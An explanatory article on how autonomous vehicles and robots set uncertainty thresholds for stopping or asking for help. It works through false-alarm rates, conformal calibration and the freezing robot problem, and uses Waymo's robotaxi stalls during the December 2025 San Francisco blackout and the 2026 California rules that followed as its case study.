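Suppose that 10 of a system's 10,000 decisions involve an unfamiliar situation, and that its detector flags 90% of these and 1% of the familiar situations. The detector then raises 9 correct alarms and about 100 false ones, so only about 8% of its alarms are correct.

This is a very good detector. The best one that Mittag and colleagues tested had an average AUROC of 0.958, and this one's is about 0.995 if the scores of familiar and unfamiliar cases follow normal distributions with the same spread. Most of its alarms are false because familiar situations are a thousand times as common as unfamiliar ones.

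Suppose also that an unfamiliar situation causes harm one time in ten if the system carries on, and that stopping always prevents the harm. The 109 stops then prevent 0.9 harmful events on average. They are worth making only if one harmful event is worse than about 121 stops (109/0.9). The table shows how this break-even point depends on how common unfamiliar situations are.

| Unfamiliar cases in 10,000 | Correct alarms | False alarms | Justified alarms | Break-even harm, in stops |
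|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 100 | 0.9% | 1,121 |
| 10 | 9 | 100 | 8% | 121 |
| 100 | 90 | 99 | 48% | 21 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 90 | 91% | 11 |

A threshold that passes the break-even point can still be worse than a stricter one. With the same detector and 10 unfamiliar cases, a stricter threshold could cut the false alarms to 0.1% and still catch about 70% of the unfamiliar cases. The system would then stop 17 times and prevent 0.7 harmful events. The looser threshold adds 92 stops and prevents another 0.2 events, so it is the better choice only if each event does more harm than about 460 stops. If an event is as harmful as 200 stops, the net benefit is equivalent to avoiding 71 stops with the looser threshold and 123 with the stricter one.

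All this assumes that stopping is safe. If more than one stop in 121 caused an accident as bad as those it was meant to prevent, the looser threshold would cause more harm than it prevented, even if stopping had few other drawbacks.

### Setting the threshold from familiar data

Designers usually have plenty of examples of familiar situations but few of unfamiliar ones. Conformal prediction, which Seo and colleagues used for their safety filter, needs only the familiar examples to set an uncertainty threshold. The designers hold out n familiar cases, choose an acceptable false-alarm rate α, and sort the cases' uncertainty scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), with the position rounded up to a whole number.

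With 999 cases and an α of 1%, the threshold is the 990th lowest score. A new familiar case then has at most a 1% chance of exceeding it, averaged over the possible sets of calibration cases, whatever the distribution of the scores. With fewer than 99 cases, the required position is past the end of the list, so the method can't provide a usable threshold for an α of 1%. An α of 0.1% requires at least 999 cases.

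The guarantee holds only if new cases come from the same conditions as the calibration cases. If the designers calibrate a car's detector on dry days, it may raise far more false alarms in rain.

The guarantee also applies to each decision separately, so false alarms can still be frequent in a robot that makes several decisions a second. Designers can instead calibrate on the highest score in each complete run. With an α of 1%, at most one run in a hundred then has a false alarm. But this raises the threshold, so the robot misses more unfamiliar situations.

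To choose α, the designers need to know how often unfamiliar situations occur, how many of them the detector catches and how much harm they cause. They can estimate the catch rate by creating faults, as Mittag and colleagues did, but a rate measured with noisy sensors may not apply to a flooded street.

Designers can test a filter like that of Seo and colleagues by running the same tasks in a simulator with and without it. They can then measure how many failures remain with the filter, and how many interventions occur in runs that would have succeeded without it. Counting the moments when uncertainty exceeds the threshold is not enough, because the filter looks ahead and may intervene in a familiar place.

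### When every path looks unsafe

A threshold can also rule out every action available to the robot. Trautman and Krause described this problem in crowds in 2010 and called it the freezing robot problem. The robot predicts where each person will go, and its uncertainty grows the further ahead it predicts. In a dense enough crowd, the predicted positions cover all the free space, so no path looks safe and the robot stops or makes unnecessary detours.

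For example, suppose a robot plans to pass between two people and predicts that each will be 1 metre to the side of its path. The path is unsafe if either person comes within 0.5 metres of it. The standard deviation of each prediction grows by 0.2 metres per second.

| Seconds ahead | Standard deviation (m) | Chance that at least one person is too close |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1% |
| 2 | 0.4 | 20% |
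| 3 | 0.6 | 35% |
| 5 | 1.0 | 43% |

With a limit of 5%, the robot accepts the gap if it can get there in one second but rejects it if getting there takes two. The same applies to every other gap of this size. Much of the spread is aleatoric, because people can change direction at any moment, so more experience will not stop the robot from freezing.

Better predictions of each person's path would not be enough to get a robot through a dense crowd. Even if the robot knew exactly where everyone would walk if it were not there, the gaps might be 80 centimetres wide when it needs a metre, and every path would still look blocked. People get through such crowds because others make room for them.

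Trautman and Krause therefore had the robot predict its own path together with everyone else's. Their model starts with a range of possible paths for each person and for the robot, and lowers the probability of any combination in which two of them come too close. In the most likely combinations, people and robot each give way a little. The robot follows its path from one of these combinations, which lets it take routes that separate predictions would have ruled out.

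The method depends on people making room. Lütjens and colleagues' uncertainty estimate did not rise significantly when their simulated pedestrians stopped cooperating, so a robot can't rely on such an estimate to detect when people won't make room. The robot could instead move slowly into the gap and continue only if the people respond.

A newer approach, used in *Socially Aware Robot Crowd Navigation via Online Uncertainty-Driven Risk Adaptation*, discards the most uncertain predictions. This can reopen a path, but the planner may then neglect the people whose movements are hardest to predict. Keeping a minimum distance from each person's current position would limit that danger.

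### A blackout in San Francisco

A vehicle that is unsure whether to go on can ask a person, if someone is free to answer. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but some first asked remote staff to confirm that it was safe. So many cars asked at once that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

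Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account to the California Public Utilities Commission, which authorises robotaxi companies to carry passengers. The first signals failed around noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual level and answers took longer. The cars were designed to wait for an answer, so some remained at dark intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

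Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars were in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, about two per car. The total includes stops for ordinary traffic and other causes besides dark signals. More than 96% of all the stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* reports that people had to retrieve cars at least 63 times, which fits the remaining 4%. It also counts more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this is probably the number of stops, since only 829 cars were in the area. At least three cars hindered emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reproduces a text message about a blocked fire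 truck that the mayor sent to Waymo's chief executive nine minutes before the company suspended service.

Waymo has not explained how its cars measure their uncertainty at a dark traffic signal, and they may not estimate epistemic uncertainty. The blackout shows that asking for help can cause problems when a whole fleet faces the same situation at once.

### One answer every eight minutes

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance workers on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. This ratio can work if the cars need help at different times.

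In a blackout, the cars need help from staff at the same time. Suppose 800 cars share staff who can give 100 answers a minute, or one per car every eight minutes. If each car needs an answer every 20 minutes, the fleet makes 40 requests a minute and the cars hardly wait. If each car needs an answer for every four minutes of driving, it spends about half its time stopped, waiting for one.

The queue makes each check take longer without making it more useful. In the earlier example, stopping was worthwhile if a harmful event was more than 121 times as bad as a stop. If a queue lengthens each stop from ten seconds to two minutes, and the burden of stopping grows in proportion, the event has to be more than about 1,450 times as bad as a ten-second stop.

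The disruption probably grows faster than that, because a stopped car holds up the cars behind it. Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and technology, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff may have to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if they handle each car's request separately.

Fortune (2025) reports that Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, saw an "operational management failure" and no apparent fault in the cars' own software. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, calls for federal rules requiring backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Backup staff would keep the checks in place but have little to do on most days. The alternative is to have the cars request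 checks less often, which is cheaper but safe only if the cars can operate without those checks.

### What changed in 2026

Waymo mainly chose to reduce the number of requests. It had introduced the confirmation checks early in its deployment, when it had fewer cars, and began adapting them to its current scale. It can now tell its cars that a region has lost power, so they make fewer requests about dark signals.

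A second change alerts staff when such requests suddenly increase. One request may be a false alarm, but hundreds within a few minutes suggest a common cause, which no car could discover from its own sensors. The company also gave its emergency hotline staff more training and introduced a system for handling the most urgent problems first.

Outsiders can't easily judge how many requests are unnecessary. At a city hearing in March, Waymo declined to disclose how long its cars had blocked traffic or the ratio of remote staff to cars. None of the seven companies that answered Senator Edward Markey's questions disclosed how often remote staff intervene, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

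The answers can also be wrong. Senator Markey's office reports that all seven companies claimed their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but that a federal investigation of a Waymo incident casts doubt on this.

California adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles in April 2026. According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds and direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of a request. The department can also limit the size of a company's fleet or where it operates. It had published a first draft of the rules in August 2024, so they were not simply a response to the blackout.

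Companies must now also report cars that get stuck in a traffic lane, and whether several of their cars were stuck at once. The California State Assembly notes that the department previously knew of such incidents only from social media and news reports.

But the definition covers only cars that someone has to retrieve or drive, whether on the spot or remotely. It would apparently leave out more than 96% of the long stops that Waymo recorded during the blackout, because those cars eventually drove on by themselves. The Public Utilities Commission's broader definition covers any stop of at least two minutes in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. That is a better measure of how waiting for an answer affects other road users.

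In August 2026, staff at the California Public Utilities Commission approved an expansion of Waymo's service after asking the company how it protects riders during major disruptions. San Diego's transit agency had cited the blackout and objected that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys. The commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) explains that staff could consider only whether Waymo's passenger safety plan met existing requirements. They left road safety to the DMV and wider policy to a separate proceeding, so the approval is not a judgement on what went wrong in December.

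### Too much caution and too little

After Waymo's cars again caused gridlock during San Francisco's Fourth of July celebrations, the mayor asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). On 18 November, Waymo paused its service in the city after several cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026).

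In the same month, Waymo was also in trouble because its cars were not cautious enough. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the DMV barred the driverless cars from all the state's freeways on 11 November. Three of them had entered an active construction closure, and another had tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic. Waymo had already recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June over similar failures. In May, it had paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were driving into flooded streets.

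If all these situations shared a single threshold, lowering it would stop more cars at dark signals, and raising it would let more cars into construction zones. To reduce both errors, designers have to improve the cars' ability to recognise each situation or set a different threshold and fallback for each. A car at a dark signal can treat the intersection as a four-way stop, but a car approaching a closed lane with workers in it should stay out even if it has to wait.
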